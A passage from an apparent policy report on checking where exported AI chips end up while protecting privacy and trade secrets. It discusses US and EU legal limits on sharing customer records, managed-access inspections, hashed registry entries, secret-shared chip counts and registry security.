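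The timetable had some effect. By mid-December 2022 the ministry had allowed enough checks for BIS to remove 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List. Russia did not cooperate, and BIS moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List.

For AI chips, 120 days is far too long, and the penalty has little effect on a company that has stopped buying American chips. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese data centre could therefore let inspectors count its chips but still be unable to show them its customer list.

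### What each check needs to see

Inspectors can do most checks without seeing most of the information in a data centre. The table sorts that information into five kinds.

| Information | Example at Merbau | Are the chips there? | Who owns Merbau? | Who rents the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware identity | Serial numbers, models, attestation results | Needed | Only to link the company to its chips | Only the number and type rented |
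| Site layout | Rack map, power supply, cabling | Rack map and power capacity, during the check | Not needed | Not needed |
| Customer identity | Names and parent companies of the hospital group and game studio | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for large customers |
| Usage records | Chips assigned, chip-hours, job logs | Not needed, though power logs can help | Not needed | Chips assigned; chip-hours only if a rule limits total computing |
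| Customers' data and models | Patient records, game code, trained models | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Inspectors can check ownership using share registers and company filings, without entering the data hall. On site, it is harder to separate the information they need from what a developer keeps confidential. A screen that lists the chips may also list the jobs running on them. A photograph of a serial number may show how a developer has wired its servers together, which rivals would like to know. Even the number of chips can be a trade secret, because it indicates how large a model the developer could train.

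Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as invasive, video walkthroughs and audits of rented capacity as relatively invasive, and signal timing and know-your-customer checks as not invasive. These ratings reflect fairly well how much access to the company each check requires, but they are a poor guide to privacy. A know-your-customer check collects individuals' names and shareholdings, while an inspector who reads labels in the hall may learn no personal information.

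### Limits on handing over customer records

An American cloud provider could break the law by voluntarily sending BIS a customer list. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer data storage or processing to the public from knowingly giving customer records to US government agencies, unless an exception applies. Renting out AI chips seems to fit that description, although Congress wrote the law long before companies began doing so.

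The customer's consent is one exception. Legal process is another, and the process gets stricter as the information becomes more sensitive:

| What the agency wants | What it generally needs |
|---|---|
| Name, address, length and type of service, connection times, means of payment | A subpoena, which can be an administrative one |
| Other account records, probably including how many chips the customer used | A court order based on specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation |
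| The customer's files, including its models | A warrant |

BIS has subpoena power under the export control statute, so it could probably get the information in the first row. That would identify who pays for the chips but not who owns the payer. The second row is a bigger obstacle to routine rechecking, because a periodic check is not a criminal investigation. Providers could avoid the problem by adding a consent clause to their rental contracts that lets them tell BIS the customer's company number, its ultimate parent and the largest number of chips it has rented. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse, could also lift part of the restriction.

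The Stored Communications Act of 1986 does not stop a provider from giving account records to a private company. An American firm with a data centre abroad can therefore share these records with a chip seller that has to check the data centre's customers, and the seller can pass them on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This helps BIS but weakens the law's protection against government access to the records. A court might object if BIS deliberately used sellers to get records that it could not demand from the provider.

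A Supreme Court ruling from June 2026 may add a constitutional limit. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a bank robbery used a warrant to make Google search its users' location histories for phones near the bank. The government argued that the Constitution does not protect this data because people choose whether to give it to Google, according to NPR's *Supreme Court restricts use of geofence warrants* (2026). The Court disagreed. Reason's *In Big Win for Fourth Amendment Advocates* (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's opinion that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location records even when police demand them "from a third-party tech company".

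The extent to which this protects cloud customers can again only be inferred. A subpoena for a list of large customers is probably legally safe, because a company's name and chip count reveal little about people's movements. A demand for every user's log-in locations, in the hope of finding a few in Beijing, would be much closer to the search in *Chatrie*, which covered millions of people who were not suspects.

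### The secrecy of export records

BIS has broad powers to collect information. The U.S. Code lets the Commerce Department require both foreign and American companies to provide information, and require that controlled goods be identified where feasible. That wording could support a duty to report serial numbers, though a foreign company with no American business might ignore such a duty.

The department has to keep much of what it collects confidential. The law exempts licence applications and export filings from public disclosure unless the department finds that releasing them is in the national interest. This hides companies' purchases from their rivals, but it also keeps the records from people who could use them to check chips. A private auditor in Kuala Lumpur, for example, would need to know which serial numbers belong in Merbau's hall. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS give accredited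 auditors access to the records through a secure platform. The platform should show an auditor only the records for the site they are about to visit.

Malaysia's request for the names of its chip importers raises a similar problem. Sharing the names confidentially with Malaysia differs from publishing them, but US officials would still need a legal basis and Malaysia's promise to protect them. They could start with the importers' names and the quantities shipped, and leave out prices.

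### European limits on owners' names

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects only data about people, so it does not restrict a registry entry that lists a Frankfurt company as the holder of a particular chip. It does cover the names of that company's owners, directors and system administrators.

A European operator needs a legal ground for giving people's names to a chip seller or to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A demand from BIS does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, because the obligation has to come from EU law or a member state's law. The operator could argue that it has a legitimate interest in buying chips, but it would have to weigh this against the privacy of the people concerned and send no more than necessary. Transferring the names to the United States requires a further justification. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide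 annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a cautious operator may send nothing. Sellers could make compliance easier by first asking for company registration numbers and the location of each parent's headquarters, and for people's names only where an owner's identity affects the result of the check.

European law also limits who can look up who owns a company. In 2018 the EU told member states to open their beneficial-ownership registers to anyone. The EU Court of Justice struck down that requirement on 22 November 2022, in cases against Luxembourg's register. It found that letting anyone see the data seriously interfered with owners' privacy and went beyond what was strictly necessary for fighting money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days.

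The Court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working on financial crime have a legitimate interest in the data, and a 2024 directive turned this into a list of who can get access. The list includes journalists, civil society groups, academics, and people who are about to do business with a company and want to avoid links to money laundering or terrorist financing. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to introduce these rules.

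A chip seller does not clearly qualify for access to a beneficial ownership register that is restricted to anti-money-laundering purposes. The seller is about to do business with the company, but it wants to know whether the company has a Chinese parent, and selling to a Chinese-owned company is not money laundering. BIS may not qualify either, because it does not enforce money-laundering law. The simplest remedy is for the seller to ask the buyer for a recent official extract of the buyer's own entry. However, this would not let the seller search for other companies with the same owner, which might reveal a group of front companies.

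### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a tested legal model for protecting secrets during a visit. Under its rules for challenge inspections, the host can negotiate "managed access":

1. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before the inspectors enter.
2. The inspectors may choose a number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing all of them.
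3. The host may ask that chemical tests report only whether banned or controlled substances are present.
4. If the host closes off an area, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing there breaks the treaty.

The treaty's members have rehearsed managed access but have not tried it on a government that was hiding something, because challenge inspections have gone unused for so long. IAEA inspectors have more practical experience, because many countries have accepted similar terms for visits to nuclear sites.

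Nobody has adopted managed access for AI chips. Under such an arrangement, Merbau's staff could switch off the screens and cover any cabling that the inspectors do not need to see. The inspectors would then draw serial numbers at random from the full list, and Merbau would not be allowed to withdraw any rack from the draw.

For each server drawn for inspection, Merbau's staff save the customer's work, clear the chips' memory and disconnect the server from the network. The inspectors run their test and write down only the serial number and whether the chip passed. If the hospital group cannot interrupt its work, the inspectors put a numbered seal on the server and test it that evening. Merbau can review the photographs before the inspectors leave. If it objects to one, both sides seal the file until a senior official decides what to do with it.

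### Binding inspectors to secrecy

Inspectors will still learn some things they must keep secret. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authorisation. This would cover BIS inspectors but not necessarily private auditors, whose only duty of secrecy might otherwise come from their contract. BIS could make secrecy a condition of accreditation and bar auditors from working for the inspected company's competitors for a year or two.

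These promises work well against an inspector who might gossip or change jobs, but they are much weaker when the inspector's own government wants the information. In 1999 US officials acknowledged that American intelligence agencies had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. China would have good reason to fear the same if asked to admit American inspectors to its largest data centres. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can leak secrets, and propose that the parties jointly vet any monitoring device before installing it. Joint teams and equipment that both sides have examined would convince a rival more than a signed promise.

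### Sealed registry entries

A registry can also hold entries that nobody can read until an inspection. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. Computer systems already use hash functions for tasks such as storing passwords, but their use in an AI chip registry is only a proposal.

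Hashing the serial number alone would protect very little. Suppose serial numbers have 13 digits, so that there are 10^13 possible numbers. A fast graphics chip can calculate about 10^10 hashes per second, so it could try every possible serial number in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, and match each one to its code. The holder therefore has to add a long random number before hashing:

code = hash(serial number, site, random number)

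With a random number of 128 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities for each chip, far too many to try.

Two rival governments could each give the other one code for every AI chip in their territory. The recipient can count the codes to get the declared total, but cannot tell from them where the chips are. An inspector picks a random sample of, say, 59 codes, and the host reveals the serial number, site and random number behind each one. The inspector recalculates the codes to check that these details match the original declaration, then goes to find the chips. The other entries stay sealed. In 2019, Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed a similar scheme for lists of nuclear warheads.

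Sealing the entries hides duplicates. If Merbau and a sister company in Jakarta both registered the same chip with different random numbers, the two codes would look unrelated, and nobody would notice until an inspector opened both. The registry's operator also could not add up the chips under one owner, or warn a repair depot that a chip had gone missing from somewhere else. A national registry run by BIS would do better with readable entries and strict access rules. Sealed entries suit governments that would otherwise refuse to exchange any list.

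### Answers that reveal only a yes or a no

The agency does not need the underlying data for many checks. A landmark server that times a chip's replies can limit its report to whether the chip is within the permitted area. Scher and Thiergart count this as an advantage of location checks over site visits, since the checks might reveal only a chip's general location. Nvidia's current tool collects more data because it is also a product for managing fleets of chips.

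Several providers can also calculate the total number of chips a customer rents from them without telling each other their own figures. Suppose providers A, B and C rent 600, 500 and 400 H100s to subsidiaries of the same company in Beijing. Each provider splits its figure into three shares. It picks the first two at random and chooses the third so that the last four digits of the sum equal its true figure. For example, A's shares might add up to 20,600, whose last four digits are 0600. Each provider keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

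| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A (600 chips) | 4,217 | 8,903 | 7,480 |
| From B (500 chips) | 1,356 | 2,780 | 6,364 |
| From C (400 chips) | 9,051 | 3,318 | 8,031 |
| Last four digits of the total | 4,624 | 5,001 | 1,875 |

Each operator publishes only the total of the shares it holds. The three totals add up to 11,500, whose last four digits give 1,500 chips. That is about 24 million TPP, twice the BIS limit for a single data centre. A more elaborate version would reveal only whether the total exceeded the limit.

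Employers in Boston have used this kind of calculation to pool pay data, but no cloud providers are known to use it to count chips. It keeps each operator's figures private but does not prevent an operator from entering false ones, so an auditor would still have to check some of the inputs. If only three operators took part, any two could combine their figures and subtract them from the total to learn the third's. The operators would also have to establish beforehand that their customers had the same parent, so ownership checks would still be needed.

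Checking what a chip is used for without seeing the work is much harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each AI chip that would compare the chip's activity with what its owner had declared and report only whether they matched. They think one version could be ready for existing chips in under two years, but most of the methods they discuss need years of research. A simpler idea is to limit the data passing in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. An inspector would have to examine the cables and the devices that limit the traffic, but would not need to see the customer's code.

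### The privacy case against tracking chips

Opponents of chip tracking argue that a location check gives a supplier, and through it the US government, a permanent view into other people's data centres. Some compare the check to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for US law enforcement to read private messages. The government abandoned the chip after security experts warned that criminals could use the same access.

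The CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison, arguing that timing a signal requires no new hardware and gives nobody access to the data on the chip. It also says that the location would be accurate only to within about 50 miles, and that chip companies already collect more revealing information, such as each chip's power use, which can indicate when a customer is training a model. Under the Chip Security Act, the companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

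The reply is right about the Clipper Chip, but its other points are less reassuring. Customers can usually decide whether to share power data with their supplier, whereas the act would make a security mechanism compulsory. Leaving the data with the company also gives limited protection from the government, because the Commerce Department can demand records from anyone subject to the export control statute. Congress could fix this by limiting what a location check may collect, how long companies may keep the data and what officials may use it for.

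Foreign buyers may distrust the system whatever legal limits Congress sets. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied having built any such functions. A buyer that fears them may choose a Chinese supplier. The lost sales would be easier to justify if the check were limited to one question and outside experts could inspect the software.

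### One list of every large cluster

A thief with access to a complete registry could find the warehouse holding the newest chips, and a hostile government could choose which buildings to attack or hack first. Smugglers could use it to look for holders with old chips and money troubles. Hackers have stolen sensitive government records before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances.

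The location of a large data centre is rarely secret, because planning applications, power lines and satellite images reveal it. A leaked registry would mainly expose which chips are in which rack, who owns them, how many are in storage and, if it included rental records, who uses them. The registry should therefore not hold rental records. Rack numbers are also of little use between inspections, so the operator could keep the rack map and give it to inspectors when they arrive.

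The remaining data could be split between two databases with different staff and passwords. One would link each chip's serial number to a code for its holder, and the other would link the code to a name and address. Someone who stole only the first would learn how many chips each unnamed holder had, while someone who stole only the second would get names and addresses but not chip counts. An official tracing a missing chip would need both, and the system could record the request and require a second official to approve any search covering more than one holder. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already withholds the locations in its register of radioactive sources from the public, for much the same reason.

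Baker and colleagues worry about a different misuse, in which whoever controls the verification system gains too much information and power. They would limit monitoring to AI computing on the scale of thousands of chips running for months, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action the system can carry out. This limit would exclude Merbau, whose 1,000 chips are too few to matter in an agreement on the largest AI models. An export control registry has to cover buyers of Merbau's size, because smugglers can collect thousands of chips from them. It could still collect less information about these buyers, for instance by recording the chips and their holder but leaving the customers' names with Merbau until BIS has a reason to ask for them.
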